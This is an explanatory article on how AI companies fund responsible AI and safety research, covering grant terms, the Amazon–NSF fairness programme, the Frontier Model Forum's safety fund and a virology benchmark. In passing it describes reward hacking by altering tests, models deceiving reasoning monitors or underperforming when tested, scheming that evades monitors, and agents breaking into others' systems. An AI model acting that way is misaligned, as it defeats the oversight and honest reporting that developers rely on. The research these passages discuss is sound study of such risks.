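# Corporate funding of responsible AI research and its relation to existential risk

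## What company funding for responsible AI research is

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) also pay for research into its faults and dangers. They give grants to universities, pay into funds alongside governments and charities, provide free computing time, employ their own researchers, and sometimes set aside company shares. The amounts range from a few thousand dollars of computing time for one project to tens of millions for an international programme. The subjects vary even more, from biased lending decisions to engineered pandemics and machines that people could no longer switch off. Companies mainly call this work responsible AI, AI safety, AI security or alignment. To find out whether a programme addresses the gravest risks, a reader has to check its terms and projects rather than rely on its name.

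### The main terms

Responsible AI is the broadest of these terms. It means work to make AI systems fair, transparent, private, accountable and safe in use, and companies also use it to refer to all their safeguards together. A typical research question is whether a loan-screening model rejects equally creditworthy applicants of different ethnicities at different rates, and whether its developers can correct that without making it less accurate. Researchers can study this on systems already in use.

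AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, including severe harm from very capable systems. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and alter the model. One question in AI safety, raised in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), is whether the model will still refuse those requests after someone trains it further to remove the refusals.

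Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that such a system should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. Reward hacking is a standard problem in alignment. Developers train a model with a score that stands in for what they want, and the model may learn to raise the score without doing the task, as when a coding model alters the tests its program was supposed to pass. Researchers want to know when reward hacking begins, whether it gets worse as models become more capable, and whether early signs can predict it.

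Catastrophic and existential risks differ in the size of the harm. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover, and the usual example is an engineered pandemic. One project in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, by the organisation SecureBio, tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can perform tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Research on existential risk includes the question of whether people could ever regain control of AI systems that acted against their intentions and resisted correction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If control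 could not be regained, humanity might survive but be permanently marginalised, which would still be an existential loss. Experts dispute how likely any of these outcomes are.

### Why the labels overlap

Responsible AI, safety and alignment are kinds of work, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe possible harms, so a single project can have several labels. A study of reward hacking, for example, is alignment research and therefore safety research, and a company that uses "responsible AI" for all its safeguards can also call it responsible AI research. The study's relevance to existential risk depends on whether its result would hold for systems far more capable than the ones tested, which none of these labels indicate.

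Official usage is too inconsistent to settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those subjects to other bodies, so a project on biased lending would fall within the scope of the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. In a 2023 fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration presented safety, security and trust as steps toward "responsible AI". The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) uses "safe", "secure" and "responsible development" in two consecutive sentences without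 distinguishing them. "Security" alone has several meanings, including protecting a model from theft and protecting society from harm the model could cause.

Even narrower terms, such as "loss of control", can be used broadly. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date". Earlier writers on safety mostly treated it as a threshold, where people either keep control of a sufficiently capable system or lose it, and losing it is an existential risk. By the looser usage now common, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has escaped control. A company that funds a study of such chatbots could therefore accurately call it loss-of-control research.

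Companies can therefore choose their words, and they sometimes choose the gravest ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the AI developer Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. The warning is weak evidence about research funding, and lists of funded projects are better evidence, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every danger it can think of.

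### The forms that support takes

The simplest form of company funding is a cash grant to a university or nonprofit. The recipient can use the money to pay salaries, usually the largest cost of research, and to buy equipment from any supplier. With matched public funding, a government research agency and a company both fund the same grant competition. The agency normally runs the review of proposals, which gives the company less direct influence over the choice of projects.

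Companies also give through pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its AI Safety Fund as a joint effort of leading AI developers and philanthropic partners, with over $10 million since late 2023. The Alignment Project, which AISI set up in 2025, has reached £27 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth. Once the money is pooled, nobody can tell which donor paid for which project. This protects researchers from dependence on a single donor, but it also lets every donor associate itself with all the work the fund supports.

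Computing credits let a researcher use a company's own service up to a stated value. They are the most common kind of in-kind support, which is help given as credits, model access or staff time instead of cash. They matter because experiments on large models need more computing power than most university departments can afford. However, credits normally cost the company less than their list price, and unused credits cost it very little.

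In-house teams are the company's own employees. They can work on models that outsiders have never seen, but their employer sets the topics and decides what they may publish. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a company spends on this work, because few companies separate it from the rest of their research budget.

The most unusual form of funding is an endowment of shares. A foundation or fund holds stock in the company, or a promise of stock, and pays for research out of the proceeds. The endowment can be very large on paper, but its value rises and falls with the share price, and the holder must sell shares or collect dividends before it has money to spend. The holder also has a stake in the company's success, even though it may fund research into the dangers the company poses.

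### Six questions to put to a pledge

Funding announcements tend to lead with one large number. Six questions help establish what that number represents, whether the funding is a university grant or a foundation endowed with shares.

1. How much is it, and over what period? Ten million dollars over ten years buys less research per year than five million over two.
2. Is it cash or in kind?
3. Who selects the projects?
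4. Who may publish the results, and does anyone have to give permission?
5. What is in scope? The list of eligible topics is more informative than the programme's name.
6. How much has the company awarded and paid? A pledge is a sum announced, an award is a sum granted to a named recipient, and a payment is money or credit that the recipient has actually received.

Whether the work counts as independent research depends largely on who controls selection and publication. In independent research, people outside the paying company decide the topic, the methods and what to publish. Independence comes in degrees, since a company may leave the methods entirely to a professor but keep a veto over the paper.

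### An example in credits: Thinking Machines' grants

The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for training open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). On 24 August 2026, soon after releasing two such models, the company offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models.

The grant call covers a wide range of research and is unusually concrete for its kind. Thinking Machines Lab suggests, for example, training a model in skills that mostly help defenders against cyberattacks, such as detecting intrusions and hardening systems, then measuring how much the training helped defenders and attackers. A large gap in defenders' favor would be good news only if it were real. The model might be suppressing offensive skills that an attacker could restore, or it might be underperforming because it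 was being tested.

Other suggested projects would test whether a filter can remove hazardous material from training data while keeping ordinary chemistry and biology, and whether a model trained on the filtered data is less dangerous. The company also asks when training a model in one narrow harmful habit leads to broad misbehaviour, and whether models learn to deceive the monitors that read their reasoning. Further projects would estimate the most harm a determined attacker could do with a released model, and how much of that harm would be impossible without the model. Several of these questions concern catastrophic misuse, and the one about monitors concerns loss of control. A company that has just published its model's weights also needs the answers, so its interest here coincides with the public's.

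Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) sets out the conditions of its grants, and a separate guide for applicants, *Safety Research Grants*, covers the practical details. Unused credits expire after twelve months, and the company offers model access and support for up to six months. Neither document includes a total budget or the number of grants. The support is in kind, so a laboratory needs other money to pay its staff. The terms also forbid universities from charging the company overheads, the percentage that many of them add for buildings and administration.

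The company has offered more cash for research on interactivity (how well a model communicates with people in real time), a topic much closer to its products. That call, which the grants directory Granted AI reproduces, offered $100,000 per grant plus $25,000 in credits. This comparison covers only two programmes and relies on a third-party copy of the call, so it shows a difference between the offers, not a company policy. An earlier call for general research and teaching, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, also offered access to the service, with research grants starting at $5,000 and $250 in credits per student for teachers.

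The company alone decides which proposals to fund. It judges them on relevance to model safety, feasibility, simplicity and generality, and, where a project proposes a new test, on whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. In its guide, the company set a deadline of 25 September and promised a review within a week. The guide does not mention outside reviewers, and the terms allow the company to reject any application for any reason.

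Thinking Machines Lab's terms constrain recipients most when they publish. The company encourages publication, requires an open licence, and claims no ownership of recipients' papers or datasets. But a recipient whose work uses the company's materials or mentions the company must first submit a copy and wait for written approval. A project that trains models on Tinker will probably do one or the other, if only by thanking its funder, so most of the resulting papers will probably need approval. The terms state no grounds for refusal and no deadline for the company's answer. The company also takes a permanent licence to use the work for any legal purpose, including training its own models. An institution can override these terms by negotiating a separate agreement, and a university with a good legal office may well try.

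The terms allow the company to publish recipients' names but do not require it to, and they do not commit it to reporting how many credits recipients use. The $50,000 figure is therefore a maximum for each grant, and readers cannot work out the programme's total value from the documents.

### Pledges about a company's own conduct

Companies also promise to test their models, let outsiders inspect them, or put a board committee in charge of safety. These promises are separate from funding research, but news reports often confuse the two because the same companies do both and describe them in the same words. A company could keep these promises without funding any outside researchers, or it could fund them generously and ignore their findings.

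The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent recent promise about conduct. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, the AI developer that belongs to SpaceX. It followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies undertook to set up four layers of control:

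- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

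Much of the accord touches on catastrophic risk, and its text mentions alignment, but it commits nobody to pay for research. An auditor examines one company's controls and reports to that company's board, whereas a researcher tries to establish something that other people can check and use. The six questions about funding are therefore of little use here. The useful questions are whether the auditor can see everything it needs to and what happens if a company ignores the findings.

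The accord offers little on that last point. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was only a start. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. AI companies made similar voluntary promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have testers inside and outside the firm attack their models, and intended the promises to last until regulation replaced them.

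The accord originally had no dates, but the six companies accepted some in early December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These details support much of Wheeler's objection, because each company hires its own auditor and the standards are internal.

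The new internal teams also make research funding harder to measure. Their staff may well do some research alongside their monitoring, and a company that publishes a single figure for safety spending could include their salaries in it.

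## Company money for university research on fairness and responsible AI

In March 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research at universities, announced a joint programme of grants for research on fairness in AI. Natarajan, an Amazon vice president, wrote in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that Amazon and the NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years.

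Fairness needs research partly because its several mathematical definitions conflict. In its last call for proposals, in 2021, NSF named two common ones. Statistical parity requires a system to make favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. Calibration requires a score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. If 70% of the applicants with a certain credit score in one group repay their loans, 70% of those with that score in any other group should repay too. Suppose that 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, which satisfies calibration but violates statistical parity. To achieve parity, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not. NSF noted that choosing between such measures is not purely technical, and it encouraged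 computer scientists to work with social scientists on it.

### Three rounds of awards

NSF made ten awards in March 2020. *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI* (Wright, 2020) sorts them into four areas: fairness in algorithms, accountability and transparency, the use of AI to promote equity, and wider access to AI's benefits. NSF made eleven more awards in 2021, on subjects including hiring, medicine, court proceedings and image recognition (NSF, 2021). The third and last round, in 2022, had thirteen awards worth up to $9.5 million in total, which brought the number of projects to 34. Each project could last up to three years. Applicants could request $750,000 to $1.25 million in the first call and $600,000 to $1 million in the last.

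It is hard to establish how much of this Amazon paid. Amazon and NSF funded each project through separate agreements, and NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the agency's public award records include only its own portion. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* probably lists only NSF's share too, since it gives $392,993 for several of the 2022 projects, well under the $600,000 minimum for a whole budget. Readers can therefore add up NSF's contributions, but for Amazon's they have only the company's original figure of "up to $10 million".

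### How NSF chose the projects

Under the 2019 call, Amazon had almost no role in the selection. NSF ran the review, usually with three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and an NSF programme officer then made a recommendation to a senior official. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each rating category. After picking the winners, NSF gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so the company could pay its share.

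By the last call for proposals, NSF had also added a rule that academics who worked part-time for Amazon could apply only if their main post was elsewhere and they acted solely in that role.

Amazon's influence is easier to find in the competition's subject than in the choice of winners. The call, issued in both organisations' names, describes fair AI as important to Amazon's own work and sets a goal of AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". Every applicant had to explain how the research would be tested or used in real systems. The call also invited work on theoretical limits, so a researcher could still apply to prove that a kind of fairness was impossible. But a project likely to conclude that courts or employers should not use such systems at all would have been an awkward fit.

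### Amazon's rights over the results

Grantees had to publish all results, data and software promptly, but they could delay publishing data and software that described an invention while they applied for a patent. The call gave Amazon no right to approve papers, whereas Thinking Machines Lab requires its written approval for most papers that its credits support. Amazon's own agreements with the universities were separate, however, and could be contracts or gifts.

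Amazon and NSF each got a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use any invention or written work from a project, and could pass that right on to others. The software rules also suited a company that sells software. Grantees had to release their code under permissive licences such as Apache or BSD, which let anyone build the code into a closed commercial product. Except by special agreement, NSF and Amazon ruled out "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

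Amazon could require progress reports, calls and site visits, but NSF told grantees to leave anything confidential out of them. Amazon's researchers could advise a project if its leaders agreed, and the leaders were free to ignore the advice. Grantees were also to meet twice a year, once in Washington and once in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. These contacts gave the company early knowledge of the work and of the students doing it, which may have been more useful to Amazon than the licence, since most of the results were to be public.

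### What three of the projects found

One award supported work on algorithms that assist officials in courts and other public services. It produced *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a mathematical study of definitions of fairness based on cause and effect. Such definitions may require, for example, that a person's race has no effect on a decision, either directly or through other characteristics. The paper proves that for policies designed to satisfy these definitions, there is almost always an alternative that everyone concerned would prefer, within a broad class of preferences. In its main example, a college that values both academic preparation and diversity could get more of both from a different admissions policy. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. The result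 gives Amazon and others reason to doubt that adding a formula to a system will make it fair.

A second paper, *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), is based on interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The practitioners often had little money or official encouragement for fairness work, so they attached it to procedures that their employers already required, such as privacy assessments. They worried that this compromised the work. Cisco's research arm and the Jacobs Foundation funded the study alongside the Amazon programme. The study shows that researchers with company money could publish findings unflattering to the industry.

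Vishnu Boddeti's team at Michigan State University studied the trade-off between fairness and usefulness in face recognition. These systems turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and the team wants to remove the information that allows discrimination while keeping what the system needs to work. *AI Needs to Learn How to Play Fair* reports the team's preliminary results, which suggest that in many cases a system can be fair without becoming less useful. That would help companies that sell such systems. The results do not contradict the proof about causal definitions, because the two projects used different definitions and tasks.

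### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

The programme drew criticism before it had funded anything. In May 2019 Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Nature* that industry should not write the rules for AI. He accepted that companies had something essential to contribute, but the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes his complaint that they had gained the power to "frame research" on how their systems affect society and on how to judge those effects morally. He wanted public money for organisations working on fair AI, with peer review and scrutiny by civil society. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports that he also wanted governments to make companies put data into protected databases for publicly funded researchers, and to strictly limit industry's part in policy panels.

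NSF replied to AIwire that Amazon would have no role in choosing proposals, that the research would be open, and that Amazon's staff could take part only if a grantee requested it or consented. It added that partnerships give university researchers real-world problems to work on and help results reach the market. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* also argues that companies have data, computing power and knowledge of how AI systems work in practice, and that researchers with more access to these will draw better conclusions.

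NSF had a good answer to the charge that Amazon would pick favourable projects, and the rules of the call support it. But Benkler's main concern was the choice of research questions, which NSF hardly addressed. Amazon's promise of $10 million came with $10 million of public money for the same subject. NSF might have spent that money on fairness anyway, since it had funded research on the social effects of AI for years, and nobody can now say how much the partnership changed its priorities. Benkler also wanted companies to have a duty to share data, whereas Amazon made its researchers and tools available to grantees voluntarily.

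The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) makes a harsher version of this criticism. Its author, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, counts the programme among several corporate efforts that steered debate toward technical adjustments and away from laws restricting the technology. He and his colleagues had opposed using algorithmic risk scores to decide who should be jailed before trial. One later award, to Bowling Green State University, resembles what he feared because it takes the use of such scores as its starting point. The project aims to explain the scores that juvenile courts use to predict reoffending, and to test whether they work equally well for boys and girls and for different races. Still, evidence that a score works badly for some children could help people who want to abolish it, and Amazon did not choose the project.

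### The end of the programme

Amazon and NSF had planned calls for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the programme ended on that schedule. NSF now marks it as archived.

NSF affected the field more abruptly in April 2025, when it announced that it was ending grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion or to combating misinformation, as AIP's *The Week of April 21, 2025* (2025) reported. The decision covered grants that involve engaging with people on the basis of characteristics such as race or sex, which fairness research routinely uses to compare people. O'Brien of the Associated Press counted more than 380 terminated projects that month, including a computer scientist's study of how AI could reduce bias in medical information. That study may have been the University of Connecticut project on the same subject that received an award in the 2022 round of the Amazon programme.

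Benkler wanted public funding because he distrusted companies' power over research. But even researchers who were independent of Amazon were exposed to the cuts when federal policy changed. A government can also withdraw money from subjects it dislikes, and it can do so across a whole field at once.

### Direct gifts from Facebook and Google

In January 2019, two months before the Amazon programme, Facebook gave $7.5 million for an institute for ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, a sum reported by The Intercept. Benkler cited this gift too. The money went directly to the university, with no public agency running an open competition for it. The university could hire whom it wanted and let its scholars choose their own topics, but those scholars would know that their institute existed because of one company's money. The arrangement therefore relied more on the university's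 own safeguards than the Amazon programme did, though the sum was similar to Amazon's maximum share.

Google gave mainly to policy institutes. In September 2023 it announced the Digital Futures Project, with $20 million from Google.org, its charitable arm, for think tanks and academic institutions. The first recipients included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the future of work. Google wanted research on how AI would affect global security and jobs, and which forms of governance would encourage responsible innovation. Policy institutes brief officials and draft policy proposals, so this money is closer to lawmaking than a grant to a computer science department would be. Google chose the recipients itself, so Benkler's worry about companies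 framing the debate applies more strongly to Google than to Amazon.

The same year, Google signed a five-year research agreement with the University of Cambridge and gave the university's new Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence a grant to help students from under-represented groups take doctorates. Under the wider agreement, Google staff and Cambridge academics would work together on shared interests, of which responsible AI was only one. Joint work can give academics access to expertise and systems they would otherwise lack. It also makes the company a participant in the research as well as its funder.

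### The Ohio State centre, where companies vote

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) gives companies a formal say in which projects go ahead. Ohio State University leads it, with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers as partners. According to Ohio State University's *Ohio State Receives Funding for New Center on Responsible AI*, NSF made the founding award in 2025 through a long-running scheme for joint university-industry research centres. NSF pays for the centre's administration, and the member companies pay for the research.

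According to CRAIG (2025), a full member pays $50,000 and gets two votes on the Industry Advisory Board, while an associate member, usually a smaller company, pays $25,000 and gets one. The centre lists eleven members: American Family Insurance, Cardinal Health, Cisco, Ford, Fortive, Honda, Merck, Meta, Nationwide, NetJets and Worthington Steel. One round of fees would raise at most $550,000. Meta is the only member that develops frontier models. Most of the others use AI in insurance, manufacturing or health care and want to avoid lawsuits, security breaches and bad decisions.

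At the start of each annual cycle, members meet academics to identify gaps in knowledge. Faculty at the four universities propose projects, and members help to choose eight to ten finalists. In 2026 the finalists presented their ideas to the board in person, and the board decided which to fund. In its call for proposals that April, CRAIG listed the criteria, which include feasibility, work across disciplines and "responsiveness to industry needs". Applicants had to explain how members could use the results. Each funded project gets an adviser from industry.

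Members get early access to results and a royalty-free licence to the intellectual property. The centre tells prospective members that joining can improve their reputation and help them recruit students. It also estimates that each dollar in dues yields $17 in research value. That figure counts the other members' dues, NSF's contribution and the universities' resources, so it measures how much money the centre pools and is little evidence of the research's worth.

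This is a reasonable way to get useful answers to practical questions, and no single company can have more than about a sixth of the votes. But CRAIG's research is less independent than the work that Amazon helped to pay for, although both programmes carry NSF's name. NSF kept Amazon out of the selection of projects, whereas companies make the final choice at CRAIG. The next table applies the six questions to both programmes.

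| Question | NSF and Amazon | CRAIG |
|---|---|---|
| How much, over what period? | Up to $10 million from each side over three years | Fees of $25,000 or $50,000; most awards $50,000 to $75,000 for one year |
| Cash or in kind? | Cash, with optional advice and tools from Amazon | Cash from members, plus advice and help with data |
| Who selects? | NSF, after outside review | Member companies, by vote |
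| Who may publish? | Grantees, who must publish promptly | The call sets no publication rule; members get early access |
| What is in scope? | Fairness, transparency, explanation and accountability | Auditing, security, privacy, safety, law and management |
| Awarded and paid? | 34 awards; Amazon's payments not itemised | Four projects for 2026–27, listed without sums |

### Catastrophic and existential risk in the calls and awards

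NSF's 2019 call does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, and it mentions safety only as one of the benefits of AI innovations. The published award descriptions concern harms to particular people, such as a patient who gets the wrong treatment, a speaker whose accent a machine cannot understand, or a borrower who pays too much. These harms were already happening when the programme began, and some can be severe. A few projects study how to explain the decisions of complex models, which might eventually help people supervise more capable ones, but NSF did not select these projects for that purpose.

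Google's two programmes began after the release of ChatGPT had made extreme risks a common topic in policy debates. The Digital Futures Project covers global security, which could include catastrophic misuse, but Google did not list such misuse among the questions it wanted answered. Google's Cambridge grant went to the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, not the university's older Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Facebook's gift to Munich was for AI ethics, which can include the survival of humanity, but in 2019 company programmes in the field mostly concerned bias, transparency and accountability.

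CRAIG comes closest in its vocabulary. Its 2026 call has a theme called "AI Safety and Alignment", but the call never mentions catastrophic or existential risk. Under that theme the centre asks whether continuous oversight, stress tests and monitoring after release can make AI systems safer. Three of the four projects that CRAIG is funding for 2026–27 deal with AI agents. One audits which data an agent reaches, another automatically attacks agents to find security weaknesses, and a third tries to make agents obey the right instructions when instructions conflict and to keep records that people can check. (The fourth asks whether methods for running efficient factories can help companies expand their responsible AI work.)

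The project on conflicting instructions is relevant to loss of control, at least in the looser sense of the term, because an agent that ignores its operator's limits can do damage before anyone notices. Companies need that problem solved for the agents they use now. A one-year project with a typical budget of $50,000 to $75,000 is unlikely to settle the separate question of whether the same controls would work on a far more capable system that was trying to evade them.

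## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, announced that they and four philanthropic partners would put more than $10 million into a new research fund, the AI Safety Fund. The partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In later lists of donors, the Forum replaced Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, his philanthropic organisation.

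The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gives only the combined total from the companies and the philanthropists. It does not show whether the companies contributed most of the money or a small part, so calling the fund "company money" may give them too much credit.

The donors wanted the fund to pay mainly for evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and for red teaming, in which testers probe a system for harmful capabilities and outputs. The four companies described the fund as an important part of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House, so some of the money went toward commitments they had already made.

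### Two rounds of grants

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund for its first year and a half. The first round of grants began in April 2024. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian explained that it had approached the grantees itself rather than holding an open competition, and it promised to name them that July. It did not give a total for the round. It limited the fund to research on deployed models, meaning those already released. This excluded some of the systems that outside researchers would most like to examine, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released yet.

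The first two open calls for proposals followed in November 2024, covering biosecurity and cybersecurity. The biosecurity call, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), invited tests of whether a model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon, for example by splitting the work among outside laboratories that each see only a harmless piece. Other suggested projects would measure whether a model knows where laboratories store dangerous pathogens and how to get round the controls on them. The call also invited work on removing hazardous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that further training cannot restore it, and on giving open-weight models safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

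In December the fund added a call for proposals on AI agents and synthetic content (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). Some of its topics were closer to identity checks than to alignment, such as cryptographic identities for agents and ways to detect tampering. The call also covered watermarks and other methods of proving where an image or recording came from. But it included unexpected behaviour in complex agents and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when their work is too extensive or too complex for people to check directly.

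Applicants to the November calls could expect grants of $350,000 to $600,000, with a limit of $500,000 for agent projects. The fund planned eight to ten projects across the two subjects, and each had to finish within a year. A year is enough time to write a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) or run a trial with volunteers, but it is short for research on a new way of training models.

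Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund directly. On 11 December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million between them. They were selected from over 100 proposals. The average grant was roughly $450,000, but the Forum did not publish individual amounts. The last applications had been due on 31 January, more than ten months before the announcement.

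The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. It has not announced how much remains. If the donors gave little more than their original $10 million, less than half of the total must be left, because it also has to cover the first round and the cost of running the fund.

There is little sign that the Forum has spent the remainder. In late August 2026, its page for the fund, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, still listed only two rounds, and its most recent news item was the December announcement. That record may be incomplete. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, appears once on the December list, but two of its directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), report "multiple grants" from the "Foundation Model Forum" in their account of its year, *2025 in Review*. The name is almost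 certainly a slip for the Frontier Model Forum. They mention work on AI agents, operational security and follow-ups to earlier pilot studies. Some of these grants may have come from the Forum's own budget, since it also pays for research outside the fund.

### What the 11 grants are for

The table lists each grant under its main subject. The Forum published project titles but no descriptions, so sorting the grants takes some judgement.

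| Main subject | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 4 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Cyberattack and cyberdefence | 3 | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Attacks on a model's safeguards | 1 | FAR.AI |
| Oversight and rules among many agents | 2 | Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
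| Misalignment | 1 | Apollo Research |

Eight of the 11 grants, those in the first three rows, mainly concern misuse. This classification is least certain for FutureHouse's grant, whose title refers only to benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design. It is in the biological row because FutureHouse develops AI for scientific research, where such a benchmark would measure how much a model helps in planning laboratory work. Morgan State's project compares how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI, and its results could be as useful to defenders as to people worried about attackers.

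Three grants are mainly about how AI agents behave. The Toronto project studies sanctioning, in which agents in a group punish those that break its rules, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of networks of agents. Two of the misuse projects, at SecureBio and Illinois, also test agents, so five of the 11 grants involve agents. Watermarks and synthetic media do not appear in any of the titles, although the fund had asked for proposals on them.

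Apollo Research has the only grant directly about misalignment. It is building monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. The monitors are "black box", meaning they judge an agent only by what it writes and does, so outsiders without access to the model's internals can use them. However, a capable enough schemer might keep signs of scheming out of its visible behaviour. The two multi-agent projects may also help with misalignment, because rules that restrain badly behaved agents could work whatever the cause of the bad behaviour.

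The balance roughly matches the three calls. Two dealt with biology and cybersecurity, and the third combined agent safety with authentication.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio developed the fund's best-known product, the Virology Capabilities Test, with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) credits the fund with supporting the test but does not specify which funding round paid for it. The first round is more likely, since SecureBio finished the test within months of the second round's deadline.

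The test measures how well an AI model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. Each question sets out a problem in the laboratory, in most cases accompanied by a picture, and the model has to identify the cause or choose the next step. The test takes this form because much of what experienced researchers know about failed experiments is not in textbooks, and ordinary exam questions test it poorly. Researchers learn it from colleagues, often by showing them a picture of unhealthy-looking cells.

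*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio made the test's questions. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer with web search. This left 322 questions, of which 221 had an image. The test concentrates on dual-use methods, which can serve both beneficial research and attempts to cause harm, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

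SecureBio measured human performance by giving expert virologists questions from the areas they had named as their strongest. They scored 22.1% on average, which seems very low for specialists. SecureBio's explanation is that the accepted answer to each question is one that several virologists agreed on, and an individual expert, trained in one laboratory's habits, often departs from that consensus. A language model is better able to reproduce the consensus because it has learned from the writing of the whole field.

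This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to people. A working scientist who gets stuck can ask a colleague, so it would be more realistic to compare the model with a group of virologists than with one working alone. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 in March 2025 for a study of how experts score when they work together, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

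When SecureBio published the test in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released more than a year earlier, in February 2024, also outscored the median expert.

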